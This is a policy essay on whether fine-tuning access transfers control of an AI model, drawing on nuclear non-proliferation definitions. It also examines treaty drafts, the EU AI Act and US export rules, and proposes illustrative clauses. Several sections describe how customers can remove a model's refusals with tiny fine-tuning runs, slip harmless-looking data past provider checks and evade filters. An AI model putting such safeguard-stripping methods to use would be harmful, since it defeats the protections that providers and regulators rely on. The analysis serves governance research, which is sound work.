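Researchers have not settled how much risk each kind of access carries. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question how forms of access between black-box and white-box affect misuse and the theft or duplication of models. Most of this literature advises companies on what to release, whereas the nuclear definitions concern who can decide to use a weapon.

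### Four kinds of access under the two nuclear readings

Under the American definition of March 1966, a state controlled a weapon if it had the right or ability to fire it without a nuclear power's concurrent decision. Applied to AI, this means a customer controls a model if it has the right or ability to get dangerous help from it without the provider's concurrent decision. On the Soviet reading, control also included possession, handling and disposal, so a customer would also have control if it held the model or decided where it goes and what becomes of it.

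The substitution is imperfect because a provider is a company, whereas the American veto belonged to the president. A government that wanted an equivalent veto would have to take part in decisions about access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes something like this, with regulators rather than developers administering the levels of access.

| Kind of access | American reading | Soviet reading |
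|---|---|---|
| Closed model, tuned by invitation, with working filters | No control | Some control, of the tuned version only |
| Closed model, self-serve tuning, after the checks and filters have failed | Control of the tuned version until the provider acts | Some control, of the tuned version only |
| Open-weight model, with a tuned adapter the customer downloads | Control, which the customer could already have had | Control |
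| Published weights | Control, for anyone who downloads them | Control |

A customer that Microsoft invites to fine-tune GPT-5 can get harmless answers without anyone deciding to allow them, but those would hardly matter for a treaty. If the customer asks for something dangerous, the filter blocks the answer. A working filter serves the same purpose as the lock on an American bomb in Europe, which stays shut unless someone opens it. The customer has neither permission nor the ability to get dangerous answers, so on the American reading it has no control.

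The Soviet reading is harder to apply. The customer never possesses the weights, which counts heavily against control. But the customer can decide when to put its version into service, delete it, and, on Azure, order a copy in another region. These powers amount to a modest degree of handling and disposal. The filter would make no difference, because Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet negotiator, regarded a veto as only a restriction on the use of weapons that had already spread.

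The Soviet draft treaty went further and banned any right to take part in the "use" of nuclear weapons. If that standard were applied literally to AI, everyone with a chatbot account would count as sharing control, and no government would accept that. The table therefore uses only possession, handling and disposal as criteria.

Even that narrower version could embarrass a government that proposed it. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's record of Roshchin's speech, the American negotiator William Foster replied that the Soviet Union wouldn't say whether its own arrangements with Warsaw Pact allies counted as proliferation. A government that wanted a broad definition of control for AI would face a similar question about the cloud services its companies sell.

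A self-serve customer may submit training data that look harmless, get a tuned version that passes its test, and make requests that the filter misses. In that case the contract still forbids harmful use, so the customer has no right to it, but George Ball's definition of control covers a "right or ability", and this customer has the ability. Nobody at the provider makes a concurrent decision, because nobody there knows one is needed. The customer therefore controls its version until the provider discovers the harmful use.

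On the Soviet reading, the failure of the filters doesn't change who has control, because the customer still holds and handles exactly what it did when they worked. This is a serious weakness in applying that reading to AI, because it treats a safe service the same as one whose safeguards have collapsed.

A customer who downloads an adapter for an open-weight model can use the tuned version without anyone's permission, which is control on either reading. But the customer could have gained control of the base model by downloading it before paying for any tuning. The tuning service supplied only the adapter, which saved the customer some work. A treaty that treated the service as having transferred the model would hold the wrong company responsible, because the developer published the weights.

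Once a developer has published a model's weights, using them no longer depends on a provider's concurrent decision, but not everyone can use them. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes releasing a model from giving people access to it, which also depends on their resources and on how usable and useful the model is to them. A person without the necessary hardware has permission to run a large model but not the ability. That person would still count under Ball's definition, which requires only permission or ability.

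Restricting the download to approved people doesn't help much. Solaiman calls this unreliable because recipients can pass the weights on, and cites the image generator Stable Diffusion as an example. Stability AI first offered it as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

People who download published weights lack the exclusivity that a fine-tuning customer has. Shevlane describes this in legal terms, saying that each user gains a freedom to use the technology as they like but no power over how others use it. Once the weights are published, nobody has that power, including the developer.

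### The argument that control passes to the customer

The customer decides what the tuned model will do, and the provider trains and runs it. Shevlane compares AI services with laboratories that print DNA to order. A laboratory that fills a dangerous order gives the customer everything they need, even though the customer never touches the printer, so laboratories have to screen their orders. Similarly, someone who wants harmful answers doesn't need the weights if the provider will run the model on request.

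The provider also agrees to each request automatically, with no employee reading it before the answer goes out. A provider that answers every request its filter lets through comes close to giving the kind of advance consent that American officials refused to count as control in 1966.

A provider's power to refuse at any time does not amount to a decision if nobody uses it, and the people who hold that power have no reason to use it when the monitoring software flags nothing. By doing nothing, the provider in effect gives permission, whereas the American lock let the United States keep its veto without having to act.

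This is a good argument, but it is too broad as it stands. Providers also answer ordinary customers automatically, and few people would say that every subscriber controls the model. The argument therefore has to rest on what fine-tuning changes. A customer who has trained away the refusals has removed a barrier that the developer built, and the change lasts. So the argument holds for a customer whose tuned version answers requests that the original refused and the filter doesn't catch, but not for the company with the chat summaries.

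Gomes partly supports the view that hosted fine-tuning gives the customer effective control. He argues that restricting the distribution of weights doesn't address the more fundamental weakness, which is fine-tuning itself. But the danger he describes is that people can reconfigure models and run them "outside verifiable oversight mechanisms". A hosted customer can reconfigure a model, but can't run it outside oversight while the provider runs the machines, unless the oversight has failed.

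### The argument that the provider keeps it

A provider can close the account, leaving the customer with nothing to run. By contrast, an ally that refused to return an American bomb would still have had the bomb. Shevlane gives this ability to cut off access as one reason, though not his main one, for lending a tool instead of sharing information. A developer can't revoke information it has shared or stop recipients from passing it on, but by requiring users to log in to a hosted model, it can revoke their access and stop them from passing the model on.

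Bengio and colleagues note that the host of a closed model can also roll out a fix to every user at once. Such a fix can remove a customer's abilities overnight, without giving the customer notice or a say, which suggests that the customer doesn't have effective control.

The provider keeps the weights, logs and filters, much as the United States kept custody of its nuclear weapons in NATO and control of their locks. On this view, the provider is in a stronger position than the United States was, because it also runs the model itself every time the customer uses it.

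But these powers belong to whoever operates the machines, and the provider's government may not be able to rely on that operator. Ansari rated twenty controls on the use of AI models against different adversaries. Against a state-level organisation that runs the model itself, he found three partly effective and seventeen inadequate, mostly because they assume the operator cooperates. If a developer let a partner host its model in a country whose government could take over the data centre, the argument that the developer keeps control would be much weaker, even if the contract with the customer were identical.

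Ansari also notes that a single request can involve four countries: the user's, the provider's, the data centre's and the chipmaker's. A rule that depends on who can switch a model off has to identify which government could force the shutdown.

Another gap in the argument is that a sufficiently careful customer may go unnoticed for a while. How much this matters depends on what the customer can do in the meantime.

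### Three weeks before the provider notices

Imagine a customer whose tuned version goes into service on the first of the month. It answers harmful requests, and the filters miss them. The provider notices three weeks later, deletes the version and closes the account. Suppose the customer has sent one request a minute:

21 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 30,240 answers

No weights left the provider's servers, so the provider transferred nothing under any test of possession. But the customer gained the ability to use a version of the model with its refusals removed. On the American reading, control passed when that version went into service, even if the first harmful request came a week later, because a state that can fire a weapon controls it whether or not it does. Uploading the data and training the adapter were only preparation. On the Soviet reading, the customer gained a smaller share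 of control at about the same time, even if every answer was harmless.

The provider ended both kinds of control at once by deleting the version. This is an advantage over publishing the model, after which the developer could not have done the same. A defender of hosted fine-tuning can fairly say that the provider's power to stop the customer was real, since the provider eventually used it.

However, the customer still has the 30,240 answers and could use them to train another model. OpenAI suggests starting a supervised fine-tuning job with 50 good examples, so 30,000 should be plenty to teach an open-weight model a narrow skill, though they would not come close to reproducing the original model.

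The number of answers the customer keeps is the rate of requests multiplied by the time the provider takes to notice. Shevlane suggests quotas on requests as a defence against people who train a copy on a model's answers, and the same quotas would limit the damage here. At one request every ten minutes, the customer would have 3,024 answers if the provider noticed after three weeks. At one a minute, the customer would have 2,880 if the provider noticed after two days. A provider that is slow to detect misuse can therefore partly compensate by rationing requests. Rationing limits large-scale copying but doesn't stop a customer from getting a single dangerous recipe, which may take only one answer.

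Three weeks is a long time if the model can take actions as well as answer questions. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra, which outsiders can't tune, needed a median of 15.4 hours to break into the UK's simulated company network. At that speed, it could complete about 32 such attacks in a row in three weeks, and closing the account afterwards wouldn't undo any of them.

The nuclear comparison is least helpful here. If an ally borrowed a bomb for three weeks and returned it unfired, little would have changed, apart from anything the ally had learned by studying it. A customer of an AI service can use the model thousands of times and achieve its purpose before losing access. For AI, whether control is effective depends more on whether the provider can withdraw the model before the customer has what it wanted than on whether the provider can withdraw it at all. A customer training a rival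 model might need access for months, while one attacking a company might need it for a day.

It is also doubtful that the provider "transferred" control in this example. The word normally suggests a deliberate act, but the customer used deception to get its version past the checks.

Suppose instead that the provider had known about the harmful requests and approved each one. Under the American test, each approval would be a concurrent decision, so the customer would never have had control, whereas the deceived provider lost control for three weeks. The provider therefore could not have broken a promise not to transfer control, even though most people would think its conduct much worse than being deceived. An AI treaty that used this test would need a separate rule against knowingly helping a customer do harm.

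## How do AI treaty drafts, export rules and the EU AI Act treat a modified model?

None of the AI treaty drafts examined below treats fine-tuning access as a transfer, and neither do the EU's AI Act or the US export rule of January 2025. Where these texts cover modified models, their rules mostly depend on how much computing the modification took, and removing a model's refusals takes far too little for those rules to apply.

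The usual measure is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs during training. A developer can estimate this number before training, when nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do. Larger training runs have also generally produced more capable models.

### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets out a draft agreement of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

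The treaty draft expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run, so it covers modified models. A developer's obligations depend on the size of the run.

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model, or to 10²³ for further training of a finished one | The developer reports the run in advance, opens its code and data to inspection, uses only approved techniques and gets written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
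| Above those limits | Prohibited, unless the coalition grants an exemption |

The agreement would count any training of a model that already existed when it took effect as further training, so the lower limit of 10²³ would apply to training any of today's models. Scher and colleagues explain that many of these models' weights are already public. Governments can't stop people from using them, but could still prevent large modifications.

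The draft thus restricts only large modifications to a model, wherever its weights are. This fits the draft's aim of stopping AI from gaining new abilities, since a small modification that removes refusals doesn't add any.

The draft contains much less about transfers of models, and no article restricts sending a model's weights abroad. The commentary on Article I quotes the NPT's ban on transferring weapons "or control over" them, but the article itself doesn't use this wording. It prohibits developing or deploying superintelligence, which nobody has yet. Article VI restricts transfers only of chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would normally approve chip sales to member states and refuse sales to anyone else.

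Customers in non-member states could still use chips in member states over the internet. According to the commentary, the coalition could also bar non-members from renting chips remotely or using AI models through APIs. This option is the closest the draft comes to restricting access to a model, and it would apply to ordinary queries as well as fine-tuning.

Two other articles might affect a fine-tuning service:

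- Article VIII prohibits states from helping anyone with banned research, including by hosting it or providing controlled tools. Scher and colleagues had cross-border work in mind, such as a company in one country employing someone in a second to operate chips in a third. A provider that hosted a foreign customer's experiments with new training methods could break this rule. Ordinary fine-tuning with known methods would not.
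- Article VII lets inspectors limit how fast chips exchange data, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a model does. A data centre with slow connections could keep answering customers but might struggle to fine-tune a large model. Inspectors could therefore end hosted fine-tuning in some places to make their own work easier, even though the draft permits every small job.

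Article XIII, which covers tests of new models, gives states no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. A non-transfer clause would take that decision away from the owner.

Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has a council of 15 states. A developer may go ahead with a reported run if the treaty's agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The draft has the same FLOP limits and also leaves runs below 10²² FLOP free of oversight.

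### What a compute threshold misses

For some large language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how the weights should change. For a model that uses only some of its weights on each token, P counts only the weights used.

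Suppose a customer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on 64 examples of about 500 tokens each, going through them three times. That makes roughly 100,000 tokens, so the run takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁵ = 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

Training an adapter would take about a third less, because the service doesn't have to calculate changes to the base weights.

The next table compares this run with larger ones on the same model. Times are for doing the arithmetic on one H100, a common AI chip, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. A model this size needs several chips, which would finish sooner. The second row uses 300 million tokens, the amount of targeted training that the AI Security Institute's filtered-data models withstood.

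| Training run | Tokens | FLOP | Compared with the 10²² threshold | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | 100,000 | 6 × 10¹⁶ | About 170,000 times smaller | 1 minute |
| Trying to teach missing material | 300 million | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | About 56 times smaller | 2 days |
| Reaching the threshold | 17 billion | 10²² | Equal | 117 days |

A customer could therefore remove a model's refusals, and even try to teach it a dangerous subject from scratch, without having to report anything under the MIRI draft.

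The draft treats a large search over training settings as a single run, which makes it harder to split one big job into many small ones. Counting repeated attempts together would still make little difference. Hossain and colleagues made about 7,500 attempts to break 21 models. If each attempt were a run of the size above, the total would be 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the threshold.

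Long reinforcement fine-tuning jobs could come much closer to the threshold. Microsoft pauses a job once it has cost $5,000. If all of that money paid for H100 time at an assumed $3 an hour, the job would have used about 1,700 chip-hours, or 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The customer could then resume the job and cross the threshold. The MIRI draft might therefore cover the largest hosted jobs, which are also the most likely to add new abilities.

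A threshold low enough to cover refusal removal would also cover anyone who trained a model for a minute on a single chip. That would include the company with the chat summaries, whose training job may be the same size as one that removes refusals. A compute threshold can't distinguish the two by purpose because it measures only the amount of training.

### A cap on transfer, possession and use

A 2023 draft treaty proposed a worldwide cap, initially 10²⁴ FLOP, on the computing used to develop an AI system. States would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using a system above the cap.

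The draft defines neither transfer nor possession, so it is unclear whether a provider that lets a customer fine-tune a hosted model has transferred it, and whether the customer then possesses it. This hardly matters for models above the cap, because the ban on use covers every customer. The cap is also low by current standards. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, so nobody could use it under this draft.

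For systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers and users would have to show that they were following suitable rules, such as outside audits and security requirements. A fine-tuning customer would be covered at least as a user, even if their own run were tiny, because the threshold depends on the compute needed to develop the system. On the most natural reading, this includes the original training, since otherwise anyone could escape the treaty by making a trivial change to a banned model.

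This draft avoids the problem of small runs, then, but at the cost of treating fine-tuning no differently from asking the model a question.

One article comes close to treating access as a form of proliferation. It would require states to prepare emergency plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, and gives withdrawing API access as an example, which implies that a model can proliferate even if no copy leaves the developer's servers. But the article deals with emergencies, and again doesn't single out fine-tuning.

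### When a customer becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission counts offering a model through an API as putting it on the market, along with releasing it for download or copying it onto a customer's machines. A provider therefore has duties whether or not it transfers the weights.

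All providers have to document their models and comply with copyright law, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

A company that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider too, but the Act doesn't specify when. The European Commission decided that a company should become one only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

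The number of parameters usually stays the same when someone fine-tunes a model, so it drops out of the comparison:

(6 × P × D_new) / (6 × P × D_original) = D_new / D_original

The one-third rule thus amounts to using a third as much data as the original training. The guidelines give examples of models trained on 36 trillion tokens, and a modifier would need to use 12 trillion to reach the threshold for them. The refusal-removal run above used 100,000 tokens. A third of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 56 million times the 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP that run used.

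The European Commission made the threshold relative so that the rule wouldn't discourage people from modifying small models. But this lets customers do more training on a larger model before they acquire any duties, even though removing its refusals would expose more dangerous knowledge.

A customer who removes refusals might still significantly change a model's systemic risk with almost no compute. The one-third compute threshold is only an indicator, and the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment, so the European Commission could treat this customer as a provider. That seems unlikely, because the Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed the threshold.

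In hosted fine-tuning, the customer may not count as the modifier. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that this may depend on who controls the model's weights, and gives API fine-tuning as an example. A company that hosts its own model keeps control of the weights, so under this test it would usually be the modifier, even though the customer chose the change.

The European Commission treats any later development by the original provider as part of the same model's life. The provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess and reduce the model's risks throughout that life. A small fine-tuning job hosted by the provider would create no duties for the customer, but it could therefore fall under duties the provider already has.

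This is a promising way to deal with small fine-tuning runs, because the provider can inspect the data and test the result. It also avoids the need to decide whether a customer has gained control. But the duty is to manage risk. It applies equally to customers in Paris and abroad who use the same model, and it doesn't prohibit the provider from giving access to any particular customer.

Someone who retrains a downloaded model at home controls the weights and would be the modifier, but has no provider duties if the retraining is below the threshold. The start-up selling GLM-5.3 without its refusals would probably have no provider duties either if it sold its version in the EU, although the Act's separate rules for AI systems might apply to the product.

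The guidelines aren't binding. The European Commission can amend or withdraw them, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines matter because they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, require a provider to recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

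Providers have until August 2027 to make models comply with the EU AI Act if they put those models on the market before 2 August 2025. The later deadline covers several closed models that outsiders can still fine-tune, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4.1. It doesn't cover GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few days after the cut-off.

### The American control on closed weights

The US rule of January 2025 was much closer to a traditional ban on transfer. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, describes a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models with both civilian and military uses. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, this would have been the first export control on AI model weights.

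Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. This resembles the NPT's ban on transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", except that a government can grant a licence. The rule also covered some weights produced outside the United States. It did not cover weights that anyone could download freely, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

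A control on exporting weights would apply to a modified model if a copy went abroad, because the copy would include the base model's weights. It could apply when a cloud company moved a tuned model to a data centre in another country, even if the customer stayed the same. But when a foreign customer fine-tunes a model hosted in the United States, no weights leave the country, so on a plain reading the control would not have covered this remote access.

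US export law can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as an export, even inside the United States. Scher and colleagues cite this "deemed export" rule as a precedent for controlling AI research. If the government applied it to model weights, a company might need a licence to show them to a foreign engineer in California. Customers of hosted fine-tuning never see the weights, so even this broader definition of an export wouldn't clearly cover the service.

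The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, arguing that the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The requirement to license closed weights therefore never took effect in practice.

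Unless a replacement is in force, US export law at the end of 2026 has no specific control on model weights, and the closest rules are catch-all controls. These can require a licence based on what the exporter knows about an item's intended use. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI diffusion rule* describes a policy statement, issued the day the plan was announced, that emphasises these controls for chips and other goods used to train AI models.

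A test based on knowledge would be useful for hosted fine-tuning. Unlike the 1966 American definition of control, it would cover a provider that knowingly helped a customer do harm. It would not penalize a provider that a customer had deceived with harmless-looking data. But the May 2025 policy is about hardware, and a fine-tuning customer doesn't receive any.

### The texts applied to three cases

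The table assumes that each text is in force and that the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In each case involving refusals, the customer or user removes them with the small run described above.

| Text | A foreign customer removes a hosted model's refusals | A developer sends a closed model's weights abroad | A user removes a downloaded model's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (2025) | No report or approval needed | No rule on transferring weights | No report or approval needed |
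| Compute-cap draft (2023) | Prohibited, like any other use of the model | Prohibited | Prohibited, like any other use of the model |
| EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | No provider duties for the customer; the provider's existing duties continue if the model is on the EU market | Allowed; provider duties apply if the model reaches the EU market | No provider duties for the user |
| US rule (January 2025, never enforced) | Probably no licence needed under the control on weights | Licence needed, unless an exception applies | Not covered if the weights are freely available |

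## Should a non-transfer clause attach to modification rights or to possession of weights?

A non-transfer clause should attach mainly to possession of the weights, because anyone with a copy can modify the model in any way and nobody can reliably get the copy back. But a provider that keeps the weights can still retrain the model for a foreign customer, or supply a version that refuses less. The clause should therefore ban transfer of the weights and set conditions on these services.

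### Three clauses to compare

The following clauses are illustrations that no government has proposed. They apply to "listed models", which the parties would select by testing what each model can do with its safeguards off.

A weights clause would ban transfer:

> No Party shall transfer the weights of a listed model to any recipient or place outside its territory, or allow anyone in its territory to do so. Publishing the weights counts as a transfer.

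A modification clause would apply wherever the weights are:

> No Party shall allow anyone in its territory to give others the ability to change a listed model's weights, or to change those weights at a customer's request, unless approved controls apply to the customer, the training and the resulting model.

A stripped-model clause would apply whoever changed the model and however they did it:

> No Party shall allow anyone in its territory to make available a listed model that has lost its safeguards, by whatever means.

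The weights clause includes "or place" because a cloud customer can copy a tuned model to a data centre abroad without giving it to anyone else. The modification clause covers "the ability to change" weights as well as changes made at a customer's request. If it covered only those changes, a company could not retrain a model for a customer without approved controls, but it could publish the weights and let everyone retrain the model with no controls. The stripped-model clause would cover retraining, switching off a filter, and selling access through an app that adds a working jailbreak to every request.

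### Consent rights in nuclear and missile supply

Governments already control alteration as well as possession in two kinds of trade. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, part of the U.S. Code, lists nine conditions for agreements on civil nuclear trade. One is that the recipient must not enrich or reprocess supplied material without prior American approval. (Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium and uranium from used fuel.)

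The same condition covers material "otherwise altered in form or content", but only for plutonium, uranium-233, uranium enriched above 20%, and material irradiated, for instance, in a reactor. A recipient can therefore make fresh low-enriched uranium into fuel without asking permission under this rule. Congress added the condition in 1978, according to the amendment notes in U.S. Code (2010).

The American consent right also extends to material that the recipient produces using what the United States supplied. A supply agreement for Morocco, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), also covers "subsequent generations" of such material. Morocco may reprocess or otherwise alter the material only under conditions and in facilities that both governments accept.

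The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a group of countries that coordinate their exports of missiles and related goods. Under its guidelines, if an item could help deliver weapons of mass destruction, the supplier should get assurances from the recipient's government. That government promises that, without the supplier's consent, nobody will modify or replicate the item, or pass on the item, its replicas or its derivatives. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own laws and decides on each transfer itself.

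The missile wording suits software fairly well. MTCR's *Technical Annex* (2024) lists software and technology alongside rocket motors and propellants, and "replicas" and "derivatives" reasonably describe copied and fine-tuned models. However, the annex's general note on software, in a text published by the South African Government, exempts software in the public domain. A clause that copied this exemption would not cover open-weight models, so the illustrative weights clause counts publication as a transfer.

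The nuclear rules are harder to apply to a downloaded model. A country that wants to enrich or reprocess material on a large scale needs a plant that inspectors might find, whereas someone with a model's weights can remove its refusals in about a minute on a single chip. Section 123 also lets the United States demand its material back from most kinds of recipient if they test a nuclear device or end IAEA inspections, but a recipient of weights could return the file and keep a copy.

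These problems largely disappear when the provider hosts the model, because the customer has to ask the provider to make each change and the provider can refuse. A neighbouring section of the U.S. Code sets out a policy of altering irradiated fuel only in facilities under international auspices and inspection. An AI treaty could similarly allow fine-tuning of listed models only in data centres open to inspectors.

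In both nuclear and missile supply, the consent right is a condition that the supplier attaches to a transfer it has chosen to allow. Both sets of rules control possession as well as alteration. The missile guidelines set a strong presumption against exporting the most sensitive items, so the promise not to modify them matters only when a government makes a rare exception. This is good evidence that a non-transfer clause should mainly restrict possession of the weights.

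Under the guidelines, a larger system that includes one of the most sensitive items normally gets the same strict treatment as the item, unless the item "cannot be separated, removed or duplicated". A product built on a hosted model could qualify for a similar exception, because its users can't extract the model. The case for an exception would be weaker for AI, since customers can use a model's answers to train another model.

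### The clauses applied to five cases

The table shows what each clause would do in five situations, assuming that every model is listed and every government involved is a party.

| Case | Weights clause | Modification clause | Stripped-model clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign thieves copy the weights | No breach by the provider's state | No breach by the provider's state | No breach until someone offers a stripped version |
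| A developer publishes the weights | Prohibited | Prohibited, because no controls can apply after a download | Allowed if the refusals are intact, but nobody may offer a stripped version |
| A bank fine-tunes a hosted model to sort complaints | Allowed if the weights stay in the provider's country | Allowed with approved controls | Allowed unless the training happens to remove the refusals |
| A customer strips a hosted model's refusals | Allowed | Prohibited only if the provider lacked approved controls | Prohibited, even if the customer deceived the provider |
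| A provider gives vetted users a version with fewer refusals | Allowed | Allowed, because the customers don't order the change | Prohibited if the version has lost its safeguards |

None of the clauses deals properly with theft. When weights are stolen, the provider's state has not transferred anything or allowed anyone else to, yet the thieves can modify the model however they like. A treaty would need to require states to protect listed weights and forbid them to receive stolen ones. Section 123 offers a precedent for the first duty by requiring the recipient to guarantee adequate physical security for nuclear material.

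For an open-weight release, the stripped-model clause comes too late. A developer can publish a model that refuses harmful requests without triggering the clause, which applies only once someone offers a version that doesn't refuse them. About a week after GLM-5.3 was released, a start-up was already selling a version without its refusals. Shutting down such a seller would not stop people from removing the refusals from their own copies.

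A bank might have more trouble with the weights clause than with the modification clause. Suppose a German bank fine-tunes an American model and wants to run it in Germany to keep customer data in the country. The provider would have to put the base weights in a German data centre, which the weights clause forbids. Section 123 is a useful precedent here too, because it lets recipients store plutonium and highly enriched uranium in facilities that the United States has approved in advance. A treaty could similarly allow listed models in approved foreign data centres.

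The stripped-model clause could also penalise the bank for an accident, because even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. The provider would have to test for this and repair the model before deploying it.

If a customer uses fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals, the clause could hold the provider responsible either for its precautions or for the outcome. Responsibility only for precautions gives the provider little reason to do more than the approved minimum. If the provider is responsible for the outcome, a single successful deception puts it in breach. The best auditing agent in the tests by Egler and colleagues would have missed about four in ten malicious jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate, so a provider with many customers could hardly avoid a breach and would sensibly close the service. States that want this result should ban hosted fine-tuning of listed models openly.

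### Versions with fewer refusals for vetted users

OpenAI and Anthropic give approved customers access to models that refuse fewer requests. These customers get much of what a hostile customer would want from fine-tuning, but with the provider's agreement.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of Daybreak, the company's programme for cybersecurity work. The Blue tier removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's own refusals. The Red tier offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI trained further to refuse less and to improve its security skills.

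OpenAI measured how often each version complied with requests for advanced help, such as bypassing a login system or chaining several software flaws into one attack.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters (Blue) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, retrained to refuse less (Red) | 95.0% |

Nearly all of the difference on these requests came from retraining the model, and almost none from removing the filters. This is the clearest sign so far that refusals inside a recent frontier model provide real protection, and that a customer who could train them away would gain a lot. But OpenAI doesn't report how many requests the filters would have blocked if the model had been retrained and the filters left on. They might have caught most of them, so the comparison doesn't show that the filters are useless.

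By the end of November, the Red tier also reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, which outsiders can't fine-tune. OpenAI required separate approval for another model, GPT-6 Cyber. So for the newest models, applying to the provider is a more direct way to get fewer refusals than using a fine-tuning service.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and described it as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5, but with safeguards lifted in some areas. A modification clause would not cover this reduction in refusals if the weights are the same.

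Banning such versions would prevent some useful security work. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and Google fixed it. A treaty could allow these programmes under certain conditions, and the companies' own rules are a starting point for writing them.

In early December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three tiers. The lowest was open to individuals who proved their identity. The middle tier, for organisations that did authorised hacking of their own or their clients' systems, allowed up to 75 approved users and required background checks. The highest allowed up to 25 and covered tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic could narrow or withdraw access if it saw activity that violated its policies.

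Both companies also restrict onward access, much as the missile guidelines restrict retransfer. OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak customers to resell access or use it in products for their own customers, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a programme that lets approved partners build the models into security products and services. Anthropic approves each such service separately. In what it calls a managed service, the security firm's staff use Claude and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let a firm's customers send their own requests to the model.

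A treaty could adopt this distinction between receiving a firm's work and using the model directly. It would have to be stricter about records than Anthropic, which normally requires data retention but exempts some organisations for internal use. It would also need to bind cloud companies as well as developers, because GPT-5.6-Cyber is available through Amazon's Bedrock service as well as from OpenAI.

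### The Open-Weight Paradox argument

*The Open-Weight Paradox* makes the case against a weights clause. Gomes argues that restricting downloads closes one route but leaves the underlying vulnerability in place, because fine-tuning can remove a closed model's guardrails too. He would rather put controls in the chips that train and run models.

This argument was stronger when the leading companies let almost anyone fine-tune their models. Gomes writes that most commercial offerings provide fine-tuning access, but by late 2026 that was no longer true of the strongest closed models. If companies keep withdrawing this access, downloadable weights will be the main route to retraining a model near the frontier, and restricting them would address most of the problem.

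Gomes also treats weights and fine-tuning services as two routes to the same thing, but whoever holds the weights can modify the model in any way, whereas a hosted customer can only order changes that the provider can inspect and later delete. Restricting only the weights therefore leaves hosted fine-tuning as a problem that the provider can manage.

Gomes criticises the European Commission's rules because removing guardrails takes too little computing to trigger them. He proposes instead that chips keep signed records only of training runs above a compute threshold. He would set this threshold well below the level of frontier training, but it would probably still miss the same small runs.

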